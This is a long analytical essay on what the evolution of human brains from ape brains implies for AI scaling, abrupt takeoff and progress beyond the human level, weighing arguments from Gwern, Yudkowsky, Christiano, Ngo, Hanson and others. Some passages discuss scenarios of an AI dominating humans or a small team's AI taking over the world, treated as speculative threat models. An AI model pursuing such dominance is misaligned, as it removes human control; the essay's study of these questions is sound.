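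Training can also greatly improve memory performance. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports on two young adults with ordinary memories who learned to repeat strings of 80 to 90 digits, presumably without their brains getting bigger. People usually do this by learning to group digits into meaningful units, and words help them group information in daily life. Some of the human advantage in memory tests may therefore come from language and schooling. Manrique, Read and Walker also cite evidence that working memory in humans develops in ways that do not depend on brain size, in *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory*.

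No experiment has shown that extra capacity is enough to produce new abilities. When adults solve analogies while holding something else in memory, they rely more on how objects look and less on how they are related. This suggests that people need capacity to reason about relations, but Penn and colleagues could agree and still say that humans also need a special mechanism. To test whether capacity is enough, researchers would have to increase it in an animal and see whether new abilities appeared. Researchers have used a human gene to enlarge the cortex of marmosets, but they studied only fetuses, so they learned nothing about behaviour. Cantlon and Piantadosi also point to larger artificial networks, which are easier to experiment on but differ from brains in many ways besides size.

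A more practical test would be to find children and chimpanzees with similar scores on several measures of memory and learning, and compare them on the role-matching problems that Penn and colleagues proposed. If capacity explains the difference between the species, the matched groups should do about equally well. If the children did better, they would probably have some other advantage, such as language or a special ability.

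Herrmann and colleagues came close to such a comparison. They found that young children outdid chimpanzees mainly on social tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the theory because a general advantage should have appeared on physical tasks too. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from others takes more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. That could explain why the chimpanzees rarely copied a solution they had just watched. It explains less convincingly why they also did worse at following a gaze or a pointing finger, which seems to require very little memory.

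## The scaling argument stated premise by premise

Cantlon and Piantadosi set out to explain human evolution, but their theory also gives a reason to expect larger artificial networks to gain new abilities. Some people compare ape brains with AI to argue instead that AI will improve abruptly, and others to argue that it won't stop improving at the human level. These are three separate arguments, and evidence for one may not support the others.

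### The argument from size

1. The human brain is mainly an enlarged ape brain.
2. The enlargement gave humans abilities that apes lack.
3. Artificial networks resemble brains in whatever made the enlargement work.

If all this is true, enlarging networks can give them new abilities too.

The best-known version of the argument is Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). It proposes that once engineers have a design that works at any size, they can get more sophisticated behaviour by training ever larger networks on more data. On this view, powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones, just as "human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains". The primate comparison takes up only part of a sentence, and the essay is mostly about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 117 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as GPT-2. *Larger language models may disappoint you*,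 which is critical of such hopes, says that the usual argument relies entirely on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2. If so, the argument doesn't depend on the primate comparison.

Gwern also suggests how a network might gain an ability and not just more facts. A network can learn addition by memorising sums or by learning a general rule. Numbers from 0 to 99 give 10,000 possible sums, and Gwern guesses that a network could memorise tens of thousands in the space the rule would take up. Numbers up to 999 give a million sums, so the rule would take much less space than memorising them all. On this account, the new ability depends on the amount and variety of the data as well as the size of the network. If brains work similarly, a larger brain would have been of little use to an ape that had nothing more to learn from.

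Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that ability depends on how many operations a brain or network performs while it learns. He estimates that humans exceed chimpanzees about tenfold by this measure, because they have brains three times the size, learn for twice as long and benefit slightly from changes in design. He doesn't think this explains human success without language, which lets each person learn from the experience of earlier generations. He thinks making brains bigger would not automatically bring another such change.

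In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, the mathematician David Mumford (2020) points out that larger brains and networks keep the design of smaller ones. A human has more than a thousand times as many cortical neurons as a mouse, yet Mumford sees "hardly any changes" in the cortex apart from its size. In lectures he trains a network with 12 parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. GPT-3, with 175 billion, learned in basically the same way. But Mumford thought growth would not be enough for general AI, because networks also needed feedback from higher layers to lower ones and a way to combine what separate networks had learned.

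Gwern attributes a weaker hypothesis to the DeepMind of 2020. On this view, researchers must find the right algorithms for each part of a mammal's brain before they can scale them up. Once they have built an AI with the general intelligence of a rat, "a human-level AGI [artificial general intelligence] is just more so". The hypothesis also assumes that size separates humans from other mammals, but it doesn't imply that enlarging today's networks would be enough.

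Cantlon and Piantadosi reason in the opposite direction, from networks to brains. They note that experts once expected speech recognition, chess and computer vision to need specially designed representations, but simpler methods with more computing power did better. They take this as a sign that "general scaling of informational capacity" could have produced human intelligence. Anyone who accepts their theory for this reason can't cite the human brain as independent evidence about networks.

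The premise that networks resemble brains in the relevant ways gets too little attention. Researchers have worked out how large a language model should be for a given amount of computation and data. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* asks how anyone could apply this rule to people. Anyone who tried would have to convert neurons into parameters and a lifetime of experience into an amount of data, but it is unclear even how many snapshots per second to count for vision. Gwern later speculated in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* (2024) that brains and language models follow different scaling strategies, but rated the idea "unlikely".

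### Sutskever's graph

In *Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks*, Sutskever (2024) showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Most mammals, including other primates, lay near one line, while humans' extinct relatives followed a steeper one. Sutskever called this "a precedent" for a different kind of scaling.

He had just told the audience that pre-training, in which a network learns from a huge body of text, "will unquestionably end" because there is only one internet to learn from. He was suggesting that researchers might find something else to scale, and he did not say that a bigger brain was enough to produce a human mind. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

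The graph cannot show how ability depends on brain size, because neither axis measures ability. A species can rise above the line just because its body shrank. Slopes also changed elsewhere in the mammal family tree, and Smaers and colleagues link such changes to several major evolutionary transitions.

In AI, by contrast, a scaling law has performance on one axis. For GPT-3, Gwern uses the formula

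loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

where *C* is the computation used in training and the loss measures how badly the network predicts text. This exponent determines how much prediction improves with more computation. The exponent on Sutskever's graph relates two sizes, so the steeper line for human ancestors is not evidence that their abilities grew faster as their brains did.

The graph may have had another purpose. *An observation on self-play* links it to a similar slide in Sutskever's 2017 talk on self-play, a method in which AI systems improve by competing with each other. In that talk, he suggested that hominid brains grew because individuals had to outwit one another. On that account, competition drove the improvement, and the larger brain was partly a result.

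### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also reasons from the growth of the brain, but he denies that size made most of the difference. Evolution can change an organ's size quickly when selection strongly favors it. Yudkowsky argues that if enlarging an australopith's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning it lies in how the brain processes information.

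Yudkowsky then asks why the brain grew at all. Energy that an animal uses for its brain is not available for its immune system. If a little more energy would do more good in one than in the other, natural selection should shift energy there until the benefits of a little more are about equal. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If further thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little to it, the brain should shrink and save the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms had made a larger brain more worthwhile. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total.

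A simple model shows what this inference requires. Suppose a brain of size *x* does *ex* units of thinking, where *e* is the efficiency of its algorithms, and each unit of size costs *c*. Selection then favours the size that maximises

*V*(*ex*) − *cx*

where *V* is the benefit of that much thinking to survival and reproduction.

| How the benefit rises with thinking | Best brain size after efficiency doubles |
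|---|---|
| Not at all beyond a fixed amount | Half as large |
| As the logarithm | Unchanged |
| As the square root | Twice as large |
| As the power 2/3 | Four times as large |

Better algorithms therefore lead to larger brains only if the benefit of more thinking grows faster than logarithmically. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that returns did not diminish sharply as hominins evolved.

But a brain can also grow without better algorithms, so its growth alone doesn't show that its algorithms improved. If the benefit is *k* times the square root of the amount of thinking, the best size is *k*²*e*/(4*c*²), where *e* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *c* is the burden of maintaining each unit of brain tissue. Making the algorithms four times as efficient would quadruple the best size, but so would doubling the value of thinking or halving the burden of brain tissue. Competition within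 groups might have raised the value, and a richer diet might have lowered the burden.

Yudkowsky's case for better algorithms depends on his claim that an increase in brain size alone would have evolved faster. Brain size is probably easy to change, since a larger brain takes only a little more cell division early in development. But large brains may have evolved slowly because their benefits didn't outweigh their drawbacks until diet, social life or culture changed. "Almost certainly" is therefore too strong for the conclusion that algorithms improved, particularly as nobody has identified the new ones.

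This argument depends on more than size. It contradicts the premise that the human brain is mainly an enlarged ape brain, at least if "mainly" refers to what made humans more capable. Someone who cites both Gwern and Yudkowsky in favour of scaling is relying on two incompatible accounts of human evolution.

Yudkowsky also gives reasons to doubt that size has a large effect by itself. Some people have brains 25% larger than average, so an increase that large does not automatically produce a superhuman mind. Brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3, which corresponds to only 9% of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that.

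Yudkowsky thinks larger brains and better algorithms each make the other more useful. A $1 million innovation that improves everything a company does by 1% is a bad investment for a $10 million company but a very good one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better algorithm helps a larger brain more. He therefore allows that adding computing power to a suitable AI design might start a self-sustaining process of self-improvement, but he sees very little way to estimate how likely this is. He considers it pointless to predict when advanced AI will arrive from computing power alone, because the amount needed changes whenever the algorithms improve.

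He draws a more limited conclusion. Human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times as large as an australopith's, even with millions of years of better algorithms. This counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence needs an enormous increase in hardware. An AI might therefore improve a great deal on existing computers.

### The argument from speed

1. Humans became far more capable than other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards.
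2. The cause was something general about how minds improve, and not a peculiarity of evolution.
3. AI development has the same feature.

If so, AI abilities may also rise abruptly. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo calls an argument of this kind "intuitively compelling" but warns that the debate around it is speculative. The argument would work equally well if the human brain were the result of a sudden change in design rather than an enlarged ape brain.

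Whether the human case was abrupt depends on what we measure. If the brain tripled in size at a steady rate over three million years, with 25 years per generation, it grew by about one part in 100,000 per generation. Technology changed much faster over the last 12,000 years, but brain size did not increase. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, allows for this difference by describing the argument as one about a jump "in returns, if not in" intelligence itself. If only the returns jumped, the human case suggests that AI's effects could suddenly grow much larger, not that networks will suddenly become more intelligent.

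AI Impacts found no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects to the assumption that AI development resembles evolution, because evolution selected for reproductive success while developers select for usefulness.

### The argument that the human level is not a limit

1. Hominin minds kept improving without each improvement taking much longer than the last.
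2. Human brains have limitations that AI need not share.
3. There is no known reason why improvement should become much harder just above the human level.

If these premises are right, we should not expect AI to stop improving when it matches humans. Yudkowsky defends all three. He mentions that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. He sees no reason for the difficulty of building minds to start "curving sharply upward just after accessing human equivalence".

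The evolutionary premise is the weakest. Yudkowsky himself thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as hominins evolved. If selection became twice as strong while minds improved at the same rate, each improvement took twice as much selection as before. Returns could therefore have been diminishing even though progress was steady.

The rest of the argument does not depend on that history. Human ability is the level evolution had reached when people began comparing machines with themselves, and it would be a coincidence if a general barrier lay exactly there. A particular training method could still hit a barrier near that level, for instance if it relied on a limited supply of human writing. So the argument gives a good reason not to assume that AI will stop at the human level, but it doesn't show that enlarging networks will take AI past it, or how fast.

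### What degree and kind imply

Knowing whether humans differ from apes in degree or in kind would not settle these arguments, because neither answer is enough to show that scaling will work or that progress will be abrupt.

| If humans differ from apes in | Scale is enough only if | Progress will be abrupt only if |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Engineers are enlarging the quantity that grew in humans, and networks already have the capacities that apes have | A small increase in some ability has a large effect past a certain point, and AI has yet to reach such a point |
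| Kind | Size produced the new ability, or a larger network can learn it | The new ability develops or becomes useful quickly, and AI has yet to acquire one like it |

If humans simply have more of what apes have, evolution did not need a new mechanism to produce the human mind, which is encouraging for scaling. But a network that lacked some basic capacity of apes would still lack it when enlarged. We would also need to know how ability rises with size. If it rises with the logarithm of brain size, and tripling an ape's brain made the difference between apes and humans, a second equal gain in ability would take a brain nine times the size of an ape's.

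A difference of degree suggests gradual progress unless its effects have a threshold. Ngo's example is culture, which builds up much faster once copying becomes slightly more accurate and might also become much more useful as groups get larger. A steady improvement in individual minds could then cause a sudden rise in what a population achieves. To expect the same of AI, we have to identify a threshold it has not yet crossed. Accurate copying is a poor candidate, because computers already copy data almost without error.

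If humans have an ability that apes lack entirely, scaling may still be enough. Cantlon and Piantadosi think so, writing that "differences in degree yield differences in kind". Penn and colleagues think the human ability needed a new mechanism, but even then a network might learn the mechanism without engineers designing it. Mumford describes a 2019 test of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence followed another, but not trained on grammar. The researchers looked for a mapping of its word representations that would make the distance between two words match the number of links between them in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. Using this mapping, they could recover the correct diagram with about 80% accuracy.

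BERT, however, learned from sentences written by people who already had grammar, while the first humans to use grammar had no such examples. The result shows that a network can learn a human mechanism from human data, but not that a larger network would develop a mechanism no human has. For scaling to take AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond apes, another such gain would also have to be possible, and critics suggest that the main human gain can be made only once.

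A difference in kind also doesn't imply abrupt progress, since a new ability can develop in small steps, as flight probably did. Progress could become abrupt if the new ability is itself a faster way of learning. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* sets out this version of the argument in order to reject it. Evolution slowly built brains that could learn within a lifetime, and what people learned soon changed their abilities much faster than evolution could. By analogy, training might produce an AI with its own way of learning, which would then improve it much faster than training does. The analogy holds only if AI training is slow compared with the finished system's own learning, as evolution was compared with human learning.

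## What evolution was selecting for, and what one case can show

The argument from speed assumes that humans rose quickly because of something general about how minds improve. Christiano rejected this in a 2018 essay, arguing that human technology and culture appeared abruptly because evolution had not been selecting for them before. AI developers have been trying to build useful systems all along, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

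### How an unselected ability can jump

Natural selection favours whatever helps an individual reproduce in its present surroundings. A chimpanzee does well by finding food and raising young, and gains little from designing technology or adding to what earlier generations knew. Christiano, whom Ngo quotes at length, adds that evolution cannot favour a skill just because distant descendants will need it. He also says it acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on their knowledge even if their group benefits a great deal.

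There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made apes much better at culture but that selection had not favored. Once circumstances changed and culture began to help individuals, selection could favor these changes one after another.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a species evolves one change per stage, and selection always favors the change that adds more to its fitness, meaning its success in reproducing. A change to its foraging adds 1 point of fitness. A change to its cultural skill adds 12 points of skill, which add nothing to fitness in the first three stages but are each worth a tenth of a point of fitness from the fourth stage on.

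| Stage | Fitness | Cultural skill | Cultural skill if a breeder had selected for it from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 102 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 103 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 12 | 48 |
| 5 | 105.4 | 24 | 60 |
| 6 | 106.6 | 36 | 72 |

Fitness rises by 1 point per stage and then by 1.2 in the fourth, a change that would be hard to notice. Cultural skill shows no gain for three stages and then climbs rapidly. The breeder would see steady growth throughout.

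Christiano thinks AI developers resemble the breeder. He accepts that a single network may suddenly start improving at something during training, but he doesn't expect this of the field as a whole. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), compares evolution to a company that keeps designing better products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. This can happen only if the chief executive has ignored profit for years, which AI companies don't do.

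The change in selection that the objection proposes could explain why hominins became good at learning from one another, but it can't explain much about farming or writing, which came long after human brains had reached their modern size.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Christiano's objection is about how smooth progress will be, and it does not imply that progress will be slow. In the example above, the breeder's animals never make a sudden leap, but they are ahead at every stage after the start.

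Christiano forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to Alexander, output now takes about 25 years to double, which is growth of about 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. Ngo remarks that this "continuous" takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) would be much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts. Christiano did not think his argument ruled out a fast takeoff, and gave one about a one-in-three chance.

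If evolution was not selecting for intelligence, engineers who do aim at it might also get there with much less searching. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated that repeating the whole evolution of nervous systems on a computer within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. But much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might cut the requirement by 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, and saw no good way to narrow this down.

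### Would simple changes have made chimpanzees cultural?

Ngo calls Christiano's objection plausible but "far from fully convincing", and divides it into two questions. The first is whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether developers will keep making every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He is 50% confident that the answer to the first is yes and 30% confident for the second, but warns that both questions are hard to state precisely. Christiano's objection holds only if both answers are yes. Ngo does not combine his estimates, but if the answers were independent, the probability of that would be 15%.

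To answer the question about chimpanzees, Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He gives a credence, which he calls very rough, that each is the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It would not help them much until their other mental and social skills improved | 40% | A skill may suddenly become far more useful |
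| It would help, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Developers who aim at usefulness can avoid a jump |
| It is too complex to evolve until their other skills improve | 15% | Developers may add new skills quickly once an AI has the necessary basis |

Christiano's view fits best with the idea that evolution did not select for culture, even though it would have been useful. Language could have been hard to evolve because it is useless to a speaker without a listener, and speakers may lie or get nothing in return for telling the truth. But Ngo notes that animals have overcome similar obstacles to altruism, perhaps by starting with relatives. Chimpanzees do behave altruistically, so it would be odd if simple forms of culture were even more useful to them but didn't evolve. Ngo still considers this explanation the most likely, because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong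 artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

The other two explanations add up to 55%, and under either one AI might improve abruptly even if developers always aimed at usefulness. For example, culture might become worthwhile only above a certain accuracy of copying, or in larger groups. Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2015), discussing *Making or breaking a thinking machine* with readers, suggested a way to check for such thresholds. If general intelligence were useless below some level, animals should have either a lot of it or almost none, as with flight. Grace's impression was that animals are spread across a range, though Macphail would have disputed even that. A spread in general intelligence would also not rule out a threshold for culture.

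Human evolution shows that a path of small steps existed, but that path took 250,000 generations and may have included a great many steps. Nobody knows how many of them culture required. A comment on Ngo's post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, is therefore too quick to call the answer obvious on the grounds that humans evolved, unless an extraordinarily lucky mutation altered some fifty things at once.

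### Would developers overlook something similar?

Ngo's lower figure, 30%, is for developers finding such changes promptly. He recalls that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about their limitations. He also doubts that anyone who had seen only chimpanzees, and no example of cultural learning, would have predicted how much such learning could achieve.

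Large jumps are rare in other technologies, as AI Impacts found, so overlooked ideas may usually have modest effects at first. Ngo replies that AI is unusual because training, not a human designer, determines most of a network's details. Developers don't understand those details well, so they can more easily miss an important idea. They may also be unable to specify the abilities they want. If they train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and hope it becomes generally intelligent, as with GPT-3, they are selecting for one thing and getting another, much as evolution did.

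Computing power also keeps growing while an idea goes undiscovered. If the idea substitutes for computing power, it matters less as computers improve, and growth in computing smooths out the effects of discoveries. If it complements computing power, a delay makes the eventual jump larger. For instance, an idea that doubles what a system gets out of its computing power adds the equivalent of 10 units to a system with 10, but 1,000 to a system with 1,000. Ngo suspects AI has moved from the first situation to the second, but says he is very uncertain.

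He mentions one consideration in Christiano's favor. A wild animal has to manage everything for itself, whereas people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities. A system can therefore be useful while it still lacks an important skill, and its usefulness may grow more evenly than its abilities.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, another reply to Christiano, pictures all possible designs as a landscape whose height represents intelligence. Evolution moves through it in small steps. If those steps led to a rapid rise, some slopes must be very steep. AI developers, who look for the quickest way up, are more likely to find those slopes than evolution was. The essay treats this as weak evidence for sudden progress. A reader responded that selection for intelligence may have started late and then worked fast, which would not require steep slopes.

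Both sides could accept that steep slopes exist. In the breeder example, a change worth 12 points is available from the start, and the breeder takes it while the animals are still poor at everything cultural. A simple improvement is most disruptive if developers find it late, when the rest of the system is already powerful. So Ngo's question about oversights matters more for AI than his question about chimpanzees.

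### Yudkowsky's answer

In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence is not general, not because nothing selected them to be useful. Nothing selected humans for chemistry, metallurgy and the many other subjects needed to build a nuclear power plant either, since no ancestor ever faced them. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky says that brains selected for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for all these subjects.

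He infers that a modest number of genetic changes to an ape can open up many fields at once, so designs with this property must exist for AI developers to find. He accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because Christiano pointed out that evolution differed from AI development and then treated smooth progress as the default.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a change in selection explains everything, because human abilities extend far beyond what selection favoured. But people worked out how to build a nuclear plant using knowledge that many people had built up over thousands of years, so not all of this breadth came from the genetic changes. Yudkowsky also conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality, since evolution had never selected for it.

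The two men also disagreed about precursors. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any powerful AI to exist first and to have almost as much effect. Yudkowsky replied that a nearly complete technology may have almost no effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but those were not simply slower versions of it. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had a tenth as many transactions. Other examples support Christiano, such as chess programs, which improved gradually for decades. Alexander concluded that Christiano had shown that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight. He also noted that Yudkowsky recommended reasoning about how AI works instead of trading analogies, though Yudkowsky kept returning to the chimpanzee analogy.

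### One lineage is one case

The rapid rise of humans happened only once, so even an explanation everyone accepted would rest on a single case. Over the same few million years, hominins' diet, hands, life span, social life and communication changed along with their brains. With many lineages, researchers could check which of these changes regularly came before advanced technology. Neanderthals and other extinct hominins aren't independent cases, because they inherited many of their traits from ancestors they shared with modern humans.

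People sometimes argue that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans because humans dominate chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay whose author calls it "underinformed musings", tests this against other pairs of species. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with lions and leopards and are presumably more intelligent, but they do not control these cats, which sometimes kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls its surroundings or wipes out the others.

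The comparison is rough, because a leopard's teeth and claws may outweigh a difference in intelligence. But it also shows that intelligence is one advantage among several for other animals, and that a body built for killing can matter more. Human dominance therefore seems to come from passing some threshold, perhaps in making weapons or in accumulating knowledge, as several readers of the essay suggested, more than from a regular tendency for cleverer animals to dominate. One of those readers added that this is still a sample of one, and that nobody knows where the next threshold is, if there is one.

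Living people have almost identical brains, yet some are far more capable than others. Grace argues that this doesn't show that small improvements in design have large effects. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may go no faster than the first car ever built. Mending the tank might take an afternoon, but engineers took generations to get from the first car to a rocket car. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, some people may be like the car with the broken tank, and how easy it is to improve on them is little evidence of how easy it is to design a mind.

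### Self-control in 36 species

Comparisons across many species avoid the problem of a single case, at least for simple abilities. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published one of the largest, with 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) describes the study's two tasks. In one, an animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in at the side. The experimenters then used a transparent cylinder, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall. The other task, A-not-B, was a version of the hidden-toy test for infants, with food instead of a toy. An animal failed if it saw the food move but still searched in the old place.

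A species' brain volume predicted its score better than anything else MacLean and colleagues examined, while the size of its social groups was a poor predictor. Dunbar and Shultz (2025) went back to the data in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* and pointed out that the original analysis had found a significant correlation with brain size only among monkeys and apes. Among other mammals there was no sign of one (p = 0.71), so the study gives less support than it first appears to for the view that bigger brains bring better thinking.

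Dunbar and Shultz also doubt that the two tasks measure the same ability. Only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task. On the cylinder task, the groups did not differ significantly, and carnivores did at least as well as monkeys and apes. But the study included few species from some groups, so their failure to beat chance is weak evidence that they lack the ability. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that neither task tests self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

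Evidence from birds, which were few in the original sample, further weakens the link with absolute brain size. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) found that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder task despite having far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reported that even a small perching bird did well. But Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that, among the birds Kabadayi and colleagues compared, those with larger brains scored higher. Brain size may therefore predict scores reasonably well within a group of similar animals but poorly between distant groups, as *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) also suggests.

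For the argument about AI, this is some evidence that larger brains give primates better impulse control. It is not evidence for or against a threshold, because these tasks are too easy to separate humans from apes. A trend in how well primates reach around a transparent tube cannot show what even larger brains would do for language or technology.

### What any observer would find

The fact that humans evolved may not show whether human-level intelligence was easy to evolve or an incredible piece of luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this weakens the argument that intelligent engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because a blind process did. Whether such intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the beings who have it will find that evolution produced them. This is an observer selection effect, because nobody exists to make observations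 on the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand are. A woman finds herself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. That made tails 100 times as likely as heads before she knew her room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

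The self-indication assumption counts overwhelmingly against the lucky scenario, because 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets would have observers if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may find this objectionable, since it settles a question about biology with almost no evidence. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist, we should be certain that they do. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the two scenarios fit our existence equally well, so we have to look for evidence that observers were not bound to find.

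Intelligent animals outside the human line are evidence of that kind, because humans could have evolved on a planet without crows, for example. If clever birds appear on only 1% of planets with observers under one hypothesis and on all of them under another, finding them here favours the second by 100 to 1. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was probably a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Evolution then separately produced learning, memory and tool use in octopuses, birds and mammals. These abilities were therefore probably not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems existed.

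Shulman and Bostrom caution that all these lineages inherited neurons, and perhaps some obscure but essential gene, from the same ancestor, so an unlikely event before they separated would have benefited them all. They also caution that a crow's brain may work in a way that could never develop into anything like human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot grow into a general AI.

The timing of human evolution also provides some evidence that the step from ape to human was easy, but less than it seems to. Six million years is short by evolutionary standards, but a short time is no sign that a step was easy if we see only the cases that succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson to explain why. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. The hardest locks would normally take 10 or 100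 hours, but in the successful attempts each takes about a quarter of an hour. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take about as long in those attempts.

The same model does make a large number of such steps unlikely. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of finishing them by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth has probably used about 80% of its habitable period, so the share of civilisations that appear at least this early is about 0.8ⁿ. That is 51% for three hard steps, 21% for seven and 1% for twenty.

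Shulman and Bostrom also conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Suppose there were five hard steps and the latest was recent. The other four would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell within the last six million years is about half of one percent.

But one would be enough to undermine the argument from apes to AI. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how it might have happened. An ancestor has a crude version of some mental mechanism, a vastly better version appears by luck, and ordinary selection then quickly adapts the rest of the brain to it. A sudden rise would follow whether the step to humans was so hard that it almost never happens, as in this account, or easy but not favoured by selection until then, as Christiano suggests.

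Evidence from earlier sections gives some reason to doubt such a lucky step. Brain size rose steadily within hominin species, apes have partial versions of many human abilities, and language more likely arose through several helpful mutations than through one. Observer selection also doesn't affect what anatomists find when they compare human and ape brains. However unlikely the human brain was to evolve, it has roughly the number of neurons expected of a primate brain its size. The comparison can therefore give engineers clues about what makes a human mind work, even if the speed of human evolution reveals little about how hard such a mind is to find.

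The fact that no other living species has human-level abilities may not show that the step from a crow's or an elephant's abilities to ours was hard. Humans spread across the world, became the dominant tool-users and may have helped to drive their closest relatives extinct. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, it will be alone whether the step was easy or hard.

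## Was culture a gain that can be had only once?

Critics of the comparison with apes argue that most of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievement comes from many people accumulating knowledge, not from what one brain can do. On this view, humans pulled ahead by crossing a threshold into cumulative culture. Language models start past that threshold because they learn from text that holds much of what people have worked out. Culture would then be a one-time gain that AI could not repeat. AI could still improve, but the human case would give no reason to expect it to pull as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees.

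### Hanson, Chollet and Pope

Hanson used this argument against the idea that a small team might discover a powerful new design for thinking, build it into an AI and take over the world within weeks. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky gave human dominance over chimpanzees as one of six reasons to think such designs remain undiscovered. Hanson answered in a summary in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) that he thought humans' key advantage was culture, which language made more precise and easier to pass on. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so no great change in the brain's design was needed. Latecomers to farming and industry still gained a lot, but chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to share the benefits.

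Hanson expected superintelligent AI, and thought its abilities would come mainly from vast knowledge and plenty of computing power. That is an argument against one project suddenly becoming dominant, but hardly an argument against scaling. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributed culture and language to several modest improvements in the brain. He said his view would be influenced by evidence that human brains differ in important ways in design from those of other primates.

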